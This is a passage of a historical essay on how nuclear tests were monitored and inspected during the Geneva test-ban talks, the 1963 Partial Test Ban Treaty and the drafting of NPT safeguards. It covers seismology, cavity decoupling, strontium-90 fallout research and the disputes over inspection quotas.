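Herbert Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, thought that the Soviet scientists had negotiated seriously. His account for American intelligence officers, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, lists three political concessions they made: sampling flights, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet soil and the principle of inspection. Before the conference, many in the American delegation had suspected that the Soviet Union wanted a ban so that it could test in secret. Scoville considered this unlikely, since the Soviet side had pressed for a system sensitive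 enough to detect a one-kiloton explosion. His inference is reasonable for 1958, but it is little guide to how long the Soviet Union would go without testing, and it openly resumed tests in September 1961.

### New data from Nevada

Diplomatic talks on a treaty opened on 31 October 1958, and all three powers stopped testing soon afterwards. In the weeks before the talks, the United States had carried out a final test series, Hardtack II, which included eight underground explosions. Two of these, Logan at five kilotons and Blanca at 19 kilotons, gave useful seismic data.

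American scientists concluded that they had overestimated the seismic magnitude of the Rainier explosion, and they lowered it from 4.25 to 4.06. Magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of an earthquake or explosion, based on the ground movement that instruments record, and each whole unit represents a tenfold increase in that movement. Because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, the lower magnitude meant that more earthquakes resembled the explosion. The scientists also concluded that first motion was harder to read than they had thought, requiring a signal three times as strong as the background vibrations instead of twice as strong.

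On 5 January 1959 the American delegation told the conference that the number of unidentified earthquakes comparable to five kilotons or more would be at least ten times higher than the experts had estimated, and that the agreed network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Most of this deterioration probably came from the trouble with first motion, because the lower magnitudes had led the Americans to raise their count of earthquakes comparable to one kiloton by a factor of only two and a half.

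The scientists who first briefed the diplomats had thought the revisions were within experimental error. The President's Science Advisory Committee endorsed the revisions, though some members later felt it had acted too hastily. The US government then handed over the new data without proposing changes to the network, partly because its departments could not have agreed on any. Soviet diplomats suspected that the data were an excuse to abandon the 1958 agreement and refused for months to discuss them.

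### Decoupling

A second setback came from Teller, who doubted that any control system could stop a determined cheat. He asked scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, to look for ways to evade the Geneva network. Albert Latter of RAND came up with "decoupling".

A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, the pressure has fallen by the time it reaches the walls, so the rock gives slightly and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300, making a 300-kiloton explosion look like a 1-kiloton one. Bethe, who had told the Conference of Experts that a cavity would not help, now accepted Latter's theory.

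Killian had already appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, and he extended its work to include concealment. Eight of its 14 members were geophysicists, whereas the Bethe panel had none. In March 1959 it concluded that a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. A country could therefore make a ten-kiloton test look like a one-kiloton test, which was still serious but much less alarming than hiding a 300-kiloton test that way.

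The panel also proposed remedies. Posts could use a hundred seismometers instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 km apart in earthquake regions could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. The panel asked for about $18 million a year for seismology, roughly 25 times the existing national support. The government provided the money, and the programme, Project Vela, soon equipped some 125 observatories around the world with standard instruments.

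Officials kept decoupling secret until December 1959 because they feared that publication would teach the Soviet Union how to cheat. For most of that year, opponents of a ban therefore based their public arguments on the Hardtack data, although they worried more about decoupling. Supporters could not answer that concern because opponents had not raised it publicly.

Small chemical explosions later confirmed that decoupling worked, but with a factor lower than 300. Frank Press, a seismologist on the American delegation in 1959, estimated that a cavity for a five-kiloton test would take about two years to dig and might cost $5 million to $20 million. Press added in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test Ban* that the work would be hard to hide, though a determined state could probably manage it. When the United States finally tested a nuclear device in a cavity, in Mississippi in 1966, it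 used a hole left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The signal was about seventy times weaker than normal. Latter's estimate had thus been too high and the Berkner panel's too low, but the engineering was a greater obstacle than either figure suggested.

### Technical Working Group 2

The Soviet Union finally agreed to discuss the new data, and experts from the three powers met in Geneva in November and December 1959 as Technical Working Group 2. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reconstructs the meetings from the verbatim records. The American scientists had instructions to update the 1958 estimates, while Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding.

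Part of the dispute was about equipment. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff seismograph, which they considered the best available. Soviet scientists objected that the data did not count because the instrument did not meet the specifications in the 1958 report. During the meeting the delegates discovered that the English and Russian texts of the report differed on those specifications. The Americans quickly had an instrument built to the Soviet reading and installed it in Oklahoma beside one of their own. Within eight hours a small earthquake showed that the Soviet version was worse at capturing first motion, but the Soviet delegation did not change its position.

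Its criticism of the magnitudes had more substance. Fewer than thirty of the stations that had recorded Logan and Blanca were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and their readings varied widely. The seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to exclude two Californian stations with very low readings, along with all stations between 1,100 and 2,500 km from the explosions. Much of that range lies in a "shadow zone", where a layer deep in the Earth bends seismic waves away from the surface and weakens the signal. The Americans insisted on using every reading and calculated a magnitude of 4.8 for Blanca. The Soviet side calculated 5.1.

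The two delegations then drew different lines through the data to relate magnitude, M, to yield in kilotons, Y:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one, a difference of 0.55. The number of earthquakes rises about tenfold for each unit that magnitude falls, so the American line implies about 3.5 times as many earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year and the Soviet scientists 7,400, a difference of almost the same factor. The Soviet delegation later reduced its figure to 3,000, which the two lines alone cannot explain.

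The lines come closer together as the yield rises, and cross at about 45 kilotons. Because the Soviet scientists had left the smaller tests out of their calculation, the lines differ most for small explosions, for which the delegations had the least reliable data. The table compares these lines with relations that seismologists established decades later, which Richards and Zavales report.

| Yield | American line, 1959 | Soviet line, 1959 | Nevada, as measured by 1981 | Main Soviet test site, as measured by 1992 |
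|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kt | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kt | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kt | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The comparison is rough because seismologists changed their magnitude scales in the meantime, but the later Nevada figure for one kiloton falls almost exactly halfway between the two delegations' figures. At the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, explosions produced stronger signals than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Nobody could have known this in 1959, since the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear device underground.

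The discussion became heated. Riznichenko suggested that a biased seismologist would choose the magnitude scale the Americans had used. The American statistician John Tukey said that his profession would look at the Soviet method "in a very peculiar way". The group could not agree on a joint assessment, so each delegation attached its own.

Barth finds that each scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality", even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. Bethe wanted one and Latter did not, yet they presented the decoupling theory together. Bethe later wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because the theory implied that the Soviet Union would cheat on a massive scale.

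Both sides may have been sincere. Barth found no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions did not tell the delegation to disagree. There were data from so few explosions that an honest scientist could defend either position. Each delegation also had a reason to prefer one kind of error. The Americans feared endorsing a system that would miss Soviet tests, and Fisk said they had been as careful and conservative as they could. The Soviet scientists feared giving the West grounds for more inspectors.

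The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, another American delegate, told Congress in April 1960 that the argument about earthquake numbers had received too much attention. Good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, and he thought the uncertainty in applying them to the Soviet Union was larger than the entire change caused by the Hardtack data. Many American delegates had come to agree with the Soviet Union that the number of inspections was essentially a political question.

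### The 4.75 threshold

The diplomats tried to reach a treaty without settling the disagreement. On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. It also proposed joint research so that the limit could later be lowered. On 19 March the Soviet Union accepted the limit and the research, provided that all three powers also refrained from smaller tests in the meantime.

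This was probably the closest the two sides came to agreement on underground testing. In May, Soviet scientists agreed in principle that the research could include American nuclear explosions, provided they could open each device beforehand to check that it was not a new weapon. They refused to allow experiments on decoupling, calling them immoral because they meant looking for better ways to cheat. Press answered that doubts about the treaty would remain until somebody measured the effect. That same month, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, the Paris summit collapsed, and the talks lost momentum.

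Contrary to the negotiators' expectations, the magnitude limit that the Soviet Union had accepted would have restricted Soviet tests to about a quarter of the yield allowed in American tests. Magnitude 4.75 turned out to correspond to about 10 kilotons in the volcanic rock of Nevada but only about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site.

On 3 March 1960 Soviet engineers fired 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported a signal as strong as that of a five-kiloton explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. Richards and Zavales consider the claim about right. Albert Latter refused to accept it at the time because the Soviet side had given no supporting details.

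The Americans made a similar discovery in December 1961. They exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in salt in New Mexico, expecting a weaker signal than the same explosion would produce in Nevada. Instead, the signal was stronger than that of the five-kiloton Logan explosion, and stations in Japan and Sweden picked it up. But the seismologists misjudged Gnome's position and put its depth at about 130 km, when it was about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake. The result undermined confidence in seismology, but it also showed that explosions could be easier to detect than expected.

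### How the forecasts held up

In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney, who had led the analysis of the Hardtack data, told the Senate that each year the network would be unable to distinguish 700 to 3,000 earthquakes worldwide from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. (Jacobson and Stein give the upper figure as 600.) By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number in those two countries was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several separate estimates.

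| | American estimate, 1959–60 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, per year | 20,000 | About 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a network like the Geneva one could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 in Nevada | 19 to 20 kt | About 10 kt |
| Earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that resemble a five-kiloton explosion, per year | 100 to 500 | About zero |

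All these errors made monitoring look harder than it was, and some came to light before the negotiations ended. American estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from just two years, 1932 and 1936. In 1962 better data reduced the estimated number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and the number above magnitude 4 from 600 to 170.

However, the estimate could have fallen to zero only with a method that Romney did not have. First motion proved very unreliable, because background vibrations often hide the start of a signal. Seismologists eventually replaced it with a comparison of body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and surface waves, which spread along the ground. A shallow earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with body waves of the same size. In June 1963 James Brune and colleagues published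 a comparison of more than a hundred earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any comparable explosion.

Later work showed that seismologists could dismiss about 90% of seismic events of magnitude 4.5 or more because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be man-made explosions. They could identify the rest by comparing seismic waves. It is unfair to blame Romney for failing to foresee this, but he can be faulted for presenting a range that implied far more knowledge than anyone had. The range rested on three useful explosions and sparse earthquake records, and it was far too narrow to include the true answer.

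### Three inspections or seven

The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites because the network could not identify every event. At first it wanted technical criteria to trigger inspections automatically. By 1960 it had accepted an annual quota of about 30% of unidentified events, which it expected to mean twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and in December 1962 offered two or three again. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven.

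*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach about verifying limits on AI, argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings. This is true of the Soviet figure, which the Soviet Union itself described as political, but the American figure bore some relation to the science. A quota of twenty inspections, at 30% of unidentified events, implies about 65 such events a year. By August 1962 new data suggested only 10 to 15 above magnitude 4.75, and 30% of those would be three to five inspections, close to what Khrushchev offered that December. But the United States had abandoned the threshold in March 1962 because it expected endless quarrels over whether an event had exceeded it. Smaller and far more numerous events now counted too, and the old formula would have required more inspections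 to cover them.

Suppose there are 15 unidentified events in a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 20% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 47% chance with seven. They would then have to find radioactive material deep underground, within an area of many square kilometres. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where the bomb had exploded took more than two months to find any. A study for the Livermore laboratory during Hardtack II concluded that inspectors would have a relatively small chance of success. Swedish scientists made the same point in 1962, and American scientists increasingly agreed. The difference between three and seven inspections therefore mattered less for detecting a secret test than the long dispute over it suggests.

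Inspections might still deter a government that could not be sure what the inspectors would find, but the Soviet Union also saw each visit as a chance for Western spying. Press thought that two or three inspections could not possibly give the United States confidence, and warned that a number halfway between the two sides' proposals would not be safe.

In April 1962 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee proposed a commission of scientists, possibly from neutral countries, to examine suspicious events and report on them. Sweden supplied much of the technical thinking. Under the proposal, a government "could invite" the commission to visit. An earlier draft had stated the duty to accept inspections more clearly, but the Indian delegate had the wording made vaguer to keep the proposal midway between East and West. The United States read the final version as requiring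 inspections, the Soviet Union read it as leaving them voluntary, and the eight refused to say which reading was correct.

Another idea, already suggested by Bethe and the Berkner panel, was to use unmanned stations. In September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists took it up in London at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of private conferences for scientists from both blocs. They proposed placing sealed automatic seismographs, soon nicknamed "black boxes", on each country's territory to record without foreign staff. The Soviet government adopted the proposal within weeks as a substitute for inspections, but the Americans welcomed black boxes only as an addition to them. Officials exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background vibrations. As with inspections, the Soviets offered three stations and the Americans wanted seven. The talks broke down on 31 January 1963.

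### Would better seismology have produced a treaty?

The case for thinking so begins with the threshold proposal of 1960, when both governments had accepted a limit and a research programme. The main remaining disputes, over inspections and smaller tests, arose largely because the network could not identify every event. If the method of comparing body waves and surface waves had been available then, the Americans could have asked for very few inspections, perhaps no more than the Soviets were offering. Richards and Zavales also calculate that the Geneva network, if built, would have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, lower than the magnitude 4 the Americans were asking for.

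Many opponents of a ban would have objected to any realistic detection network. In 1962 a panel under Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze estimated that the proposed system could not detect explosions in volcanic rock smaller than 1.5 to 3 kilotons. Nitze warned that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below that level. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that decoupling could weaken a signal by a factor of 200. Even if the two governments had agreed on how many inspections to allow, a complete ban would probably not have won the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate.

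The American delegation to the Moscow negotiations in July 1963 included one seismologist, Press. He asked to meet his Soviet counterparts and was told that they were all away or unavailable. Within days the delegations gave up on a complete ban and turned to a treaty that left underground testing legal.

Later events are the best evidence that seismology was not the decisive obstacle. By the late 1960s, stations outside the Soviet Union could meet the standard the United States had set in 1963, but governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996. Better estimates might have helped in 1960, when both leaders wanted an agreement and had already accepted most of its terms. After the two countries settled for a partial ban, their weapons laboratories moved testing underground, where the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests over the next three decades.

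## Fallout research and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The treaty the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned the tests that spread most of the radioactive fallout but left underground testing legal. Researchers had spent years measuring fallout and arguing about its dangers, and their work made nuclear testing a public health issue. This research influenced the final agreement less than popular accounts suggest.

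### The Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. American scientists had expected a yield of about 8 megatons (8 million tonnes of TNT), but the bomb produced 15. According to a military analysis from that May, the explosion had contaminated about 13,000 square kilometres heavily enough to endanger human life (in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents; Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Several became seriously ill and one died. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan.

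A large explosion near the ground sucks up soil or coral, which mixes with the radioactive remains of the bomb. The heavier particles fall within hours, mostly downwind. A hydrogen bomb also lifts fine particles into the stratosphere, and these come down around the world over months or years. Testing in remote places therefore protected people from only part of the fallout.

The Atomic Energy Commission was the main official source of information about the risks of its own tests. Critics attacked its February 1955 report on fallout as a biased defence of testing. According to Burr and Montford, the commission publicly denied that tests harmed health while its internal studies raised questions about contaminated food. The people who ran the tests took local fallout seriously. Gerald Johnson, who directed the Livermore laboratory's tests, recalled that in 1956 he waited up to three weeks for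 a favourable wind. Richards and Zavales quote him as saying that such concerns encouraged the development of underground testing.

### Strontium-90 in milk and teeth

Much of the research concerned strontium-90, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split and takes about 29 years to lose half its radioactivity. Strontium resembles calcium chemically, so it follows calcium through the food chain. Rain and snow carry it to the soil, plants absorb it, and cows that eat the plants pass it into their milk. Milk supplied about half the strontium-90 in the human diet, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet*. Growing children build strontium-90 into their bones and teeth. Researchers feared that its radiation would cause bone cancer and, by reaching the bone marrow, leukaemia.

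Scientists and other citizens of St. Louis founded the committee in April 1958 and began collecting baby teeth that December. A baby tooth takes up strontium as it forms, before birth and in the first year or so of life, and then keeps most of it. Each tooth therefore showed roughly how much strontium-90 a child had absorbed at a known time. Children shed these teeth naturally from about age six.

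Volunteers under the physician Louise Reiss distributed forms through schools, libraries and drugstores. The US Public Health Service gave a five-year grant of $197,454 for a laboratory at Washington University, according to the university's Becker Medical Library. The laboratory did not start work until 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The survey collected about 320,000 teeth, but the researchers never used some 100,000 of them.

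The average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. But children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969, so nobody could have known this figure when the Senate voted on the treaty. The teeth available by then came from children born no later than about 1957. The ratio is so high partly because there was very little strontium-90 in 1950. The survey measured the children's exposure but did not track whether they became ill.

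The committee also studied iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity in eight days but can reach a child's thyroid quickly through fresh milk. In August 1963 it reported that tests in Nevada had exposed about 3,000 children, mostly in the Mountain West, to excessive doses. It expected 10 to 12 cases of thyroid cancer. Senator Frank Church of Idaho cited these findings in the debate on the treaty (Congressional Record, 1963).

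### Pauling and Teller

Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1954, was the best-known scientific critic of testing. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by about 9,000 scientists from 43 countries. The FBI was watching him closely, and the State Department had denied him a passport for a time, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

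The physicists Edward Teller and Albert Latter, who would soon make evasion a central issue in the test-ban talks, answered the petition in Life magazine. They argued that natural radiation and medical X-rays were more dangerous than fallout, and that the risk of leukaemia or bone cancer from fallout was negligible. On 20 February 1958 Pauling and Teller debated the subject on television in San Francisco. Pauling estimated that continued testing at the current rate would cause genetic diseases in 15,000 children a year. Teller replied that nobody had proved harm with clear statistics, and that very small amounts of radiation might even be helpful.

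Scientists disagreed about whether low doses of radiation were harmful. In 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis published an analysis of leukaemia in people exposed to radiation, which challenged the common belief that doses below some threshold were harmless. Linus Pauling used Lewis's estimates. If there is a safe threshold, fallout might kill nobody, but if risk rises in proportion to dose, the expected number of deaths is the average dose multiplied by the risk per unit of dose and the number of people exposed.

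But even two people who agreed on dose and risk could reach opposite conclusions. If fallout gave everyone an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying of cancer, it would kill 30,000 of the roughly three billion people alive at the time. Pauling counted total deaths, while Teller compared each person's risk with familiar ones and said that smoking shortened lives far more. Pauling conceded that fallout's effect was very small compared with others, perhaps one per cent, but he estimated that one more British hydrogen bomb test would cause 1,000 deaths from leukaemia.

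The comparison with smoking left out consent. Smokers choose their risk, but a government that tests a bomb imposes one on people in other countries and on children not yet born. President Kennedy later made this argument, saying that fallout was "not a natural health hazard" and "not a statistical issue". Teller answered that testing deterred war and protected freedom, which he thought worth the risk, and measuring strontium-90 could not settle that disagreement.

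In 2001, American government researchers tentatively estimated that fallout might have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, or about one for every 15,000 Americans alive in the mid-1950s. Pauling could have cited the total number of deaths, while Teller could have cited the small risk to each person. The estimate is evidence against Teller's suggestion that fallout might be harmless, but it does not disprove it, because researchers still have to infer the effects of low doses from those of higher ones.

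Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate* praises both Pauling and Teller for making their values plain. Jacobson and Stein are more critical, arguing that both men mixed political judgments with scientific ones, which made it harder for the public to distinguish the two kinds. But they add that the men's convictions helped sustain progress on policy.

Government agencies continued to reassure the public. According to Time's *The Atom*, the Public Health Service said after the Soviet Union resumed testing that fallout levels did not "warrant undue public concern", though it admitted that the tests added to the risk of disease and genetic damage. Teller and Ernest Lawrence had also promoted a "clean" hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout. Richards and Zavales point out that such a bomb would have needed to have a very high yield and explode very high in the atmosphere.

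### Why the treaty needed no inspections

The Conference of Experts had agreed in 1958 that explosions in the air and under water were fairly easy to detect. Their sound and debris travel far beyond the test site, so each government could watch for violations from its own territory, ships and aircraft, without trusting the other side's records or visiting its test sites.

Space was harder to monitor, but Harold Brown, by then the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate that instruments could detect a ten-kiloton explosion up to 100 million kilometres away, about two-thirds of the distance to the Sun. Satellites due for launch soon would extend the range. He also said that no country could test above one kiloton in the atmosphere or at high altitude and be reasonably sure of escaping detection. Smaller tests could still go undetected, but senators hardly discussed this. According to the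 Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), no witness offered a technical argument for inspections.

Senator Albert Gore said in 1958 that the United States could police a ban on atmospheric tests with its own instruments. Eisenhower proposed such a ban in April 1959, but the United States demanded extensive controls until 1961. Khrushchev refused any partial ban unless the other powers also promised to stop testing underground, without inspections. He dropped that condition on 2 July 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, worked from a Western draft nearly a year old, and initialled the treaty ten days later.

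### The bargain in the Senate

The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, and Kennedy could hardly get one if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, opposed it. That April they had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. In August they told senators that the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable", provided the government adopted four safeguards:

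- a comprehensive programme of underground tests
- well-supported weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better equipment for detecting foreign tests

The administration agreed, and the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a device underground in Nevada on the day the Senate Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings. The Republican and Democratic leaders, Everett Dirksen and Mike Mansfield, also asked Kennedy for written assurances. In his letter Kennedy promised to carry out the underground programme "vigorously and diligently".

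The directors of the two main weapons laboratories disagreed about the treaty. Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos, speaking for himself and most of his staff, supported it and thought that underground tests could reduce the risks. John Foster of Livermore called it "disadvantageous" on purely technical and military grounds. Of the four directors Livermore had had by then, Foster and Teller opposed the treaty, while Herbert York and Harold Brown supported it. All four knew how bombs worked, so technical knowledge alone cannot explain the split. York and Brown had since run research at the Pentagon, where they had to weigh nuclear tests against other ways of spending the defence budget. Jacobson and Stein suggest that this experience influenced Brown, and York's career fits the same explanation.

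Opponents said the United States needed atmospheric tests to develop very large bombs, check whether missile silos could survive an attack, and build defences against missiles. Teller warned that the Soviet Union might secretly prepare a missile defence, leave the treaty, and perfect the system with hundreds of explosions in a week. Brown answered that the hard parts of missile defence were tracking many objects at once and telling warheads from decoys, which had little to do with nuclear tests. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the treaty would prolong the American lead in smaller weapons, and that the United States had repeatedly chosen not to build the largest ones.

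Pauling and Hans Bethe also supported the treaty, as did the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation reported that many senators were puzzled to hear scientists contradict one another. It thought that most of the scientists had kept to technical matters they knew, but singled out Teller for ranging widely beyond them.

Dirksen had a long private meeting with Teller and received petitions against the treaty with 10,000 names. He supported the treaty anyway, partly because the Republican platform of 1960 had called for an early end to atmospheric tests. On 24 September the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. It took effect in October, on the day the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize for 1962.

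The treaty was a clear success for public health, although France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. It was a much smaller gain for arms control and did little to slow weapons development. The promises that won over the Joint Chiefs committed the government to more underground testing than it had planned, and such tests became routine. Several witnesses feared that the treaty would speed up the arms race. A 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books described the treaty as the outstanding example of delusion in disarmament talks, which is too harsh, since it did stop most fallout.

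### What produced the treaty?

The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) credits the baby tooth survey with persuading Kennedy to sign. The dates make this unlikely, because Eisenhower had offered to ban atmospheric tests two years before the tooth laboratory opened, and Kennedy offered the same in 1961 and 1962. Eric Reiss, a physician at Washington University, did present tooth results to the Senate in 1963, and Church listed fallout among his reasons for expecting both countries to keep the treaty. But the main disputes at the hearings were about Soviet intentions and the military balance rather than health.

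Fallout research and public protest had more influence in the 1950s. American public support for a test ban rose from 20% in 1954 to 63% in 1957. Eisenhower's advisers had left him unconvinced that fallout was a great danger, but he still worried in 1954 that other countries saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth the country's "moral isolation". These concerns helped bring the United States into negotiations that its weapons establishment did not want.

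Kennedy also feared that nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963 he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he hoped that a test ban would restrain or isolate China. This fear explains why he kept pursuing a ban better than it explains the treaty's terms, which still allowed a new nuclear power to test underground. Burr and Montford report that some of his advisers doubted a partial ban would stop anyone but thought it "worth a try".

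Agreement came in 1963 because the Soviet position changed. The United States had already offered a partial ban several times, so the factors described above do not explain the timing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought both countries close to war and made their leaders more eager to reach an agreement, but talks on a complete ban still broke down three months later. Khrushchev's quarrel with China became much worse in the summer of 1963, and Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order to isolate the Chinese. The Soviet Union had also just finished two years of heavy testing. The American documents cannot show which of these mattered most to Khrushchev.

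Fallout helps to explain why a partial ban was worth having. The treaty let both sides go on developing weapons underground, so its main benefit to the public was reduced fallout. Moving tests underground probably weakened the case for a complete ban afterwards, because underground tests put far less strontium-90 into children's milk.

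## Safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did not stop more countries from building nuclear weapons, and China exploded its first bomb in October 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union turned to a treaty aimed directly at proliferation, the NPT, which opened for signature in July 1968. Diplomats wrote its central bargain between states with and without nuclear weapons. Article III requires the states without them to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. It does not specify where inspectors may go, how often they may visit or how much missing material they must be able to detect. Nuclear officials, engineers and statisticians worked out these details over the next ten years.

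### How diplomats settled Article III

Disagreement over the inspection clause nearly prevented the treaty. Six Western European countries already belonged to Euratom, a regional nuclear agency with its own inspectors. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspections in all of them except France, but West Germany and Italy did not want to admit inspectors who might be Soviet citizens. *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) describes the deadlock from the American side. Under the first American draft, in 1965, members would only "cooperate in facilitating" inspections by the IAEA or an equivalent body, and a later draft left out the inspection article.

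An American official suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's inspectors like outside auditors, who check the books from time to time. The Euratom countries could not agree on the idea. Bunn and a Soviet diplomat, Roland Timerbaev, discussed it on walks in the mountains near Geneva. They then drafted a text, with one colleague each, that neither side had authority to offer, and each delegation reported it to its capital as the other side's proposal. The final version, which the two governments presented in January 1968, does not mention Euratom but lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States".

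This wording postponed the dispute. The Euratom members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had acceptable inspection rules, and Japan waited for West Germany. The countries with the most to lose from strict inspections therefore had great influence over the technical work that followed.

### The fear of industrial espionage

The IAEA's founding statute gave inspectors access at all times to all places and data. Von Baeckmann recalls in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* that industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared such inspections would raise their companies' costs and expose their secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would face neither problem.

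West German officials disagreed about how serious the danger of espionage was. In May 1968 Ambassador Swidbert Schnippenkoetter told Australian diplomats that it was no longer an issue. His colleague Rolf Ramisch countered that small adjustments to reactor fuel could be worth a great deal over time, so companies that made or reprocessed fuel had real secrets to protect, according to the diplomats' cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1968).

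The fear of commercial espionage was genuine, but it was also convenient for officials who wanted weak inspections for other reasons. Küntzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, a history he completed in 1992 from interviews and government papers, argues that West Germany wanted to keep open the possibility of a European nuclear force, which strict IAEA inspections would have obstructed. Bunn also thought that West Germany and Italy had doubts about giving up nuclear weapons for good. Schnippenkoetter told the Australians that West Germany understood the treaty to permit any nuclear work short of assembling a weapon.

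In December 1967 the United States and Britain tried to reassure these countries by offering to open their own civil plants to IAEA inspection. Because both already had nuclear weapons, inspections could not prevent them from acquiring the bomb and could only show that the burden was equal. This equality was mostly symbolic. Küntzel reports that in 1985 the IAEA was inspecting four of about 250 civil nuclear plants in the United States.

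### The Karlsruhe system

West Germany's technical answer came from its nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe, where the physicist Wolf Häfele led work on fast breeder reactors. These would use tonnes of plutonium, and the industry did not want inspectors interrupting production. *Safeguards System Studies and Fuel Cycle Analysis* (Häfele, Gmelin and colleagues, 1968) proposed that inspectors follow the nuclear material instead of watching the whole plant.

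Their system started with containment. Reactor vessels, thick-walled cells and sealed boxes already enclose most nuclear material for safety reasons, so it can enter and leave only through a few openings. Inspectors would measure the flow at these openings and at a few other "strategic points". Once or twice a year, the operator would flush the material out of the equipment so that inspectors could measure it. Whatever had entered the plant must either have left it or still be there, so inspectors would not need to see the industrial process itself.

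The group wanted to judge inspectors' success by a numerical standard, which required the account to balance to within *y* per cent with *x* per cent confidence. Engineers could calculate what any pair of numbers would require, but the choice of numbers was political. The researchers simulated reprocessing plants and found that the largest uncertainty arose where dissolved fuel entered the process. They also tried the system in a plutonium fuel plant at Karlsruhe and concluded that it could work in existing plants of that type. They acknowledged that measurement errors would always prevent inspectors from knowing for certain how much an operator had taken.

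The diplomats had written the idea into the NPT's preamble, which supports monitoring the flow of material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". Yet the Karlsruhe group had begun active work only in August 1967, less than a year before the treaty opened for signature. The group predicted that tamper-proof instruments would gradually replace inspectors, but Küntzel found more than twenty years later that inspectors were still indispensable. The researchers also had a conflict of interest, since they worked at the centre of the breeder programme whose inspections they were designing. This helps to explain why they put so much weight on leaving operators undisturbed, though it does not make their method wrong.

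### The model agreement

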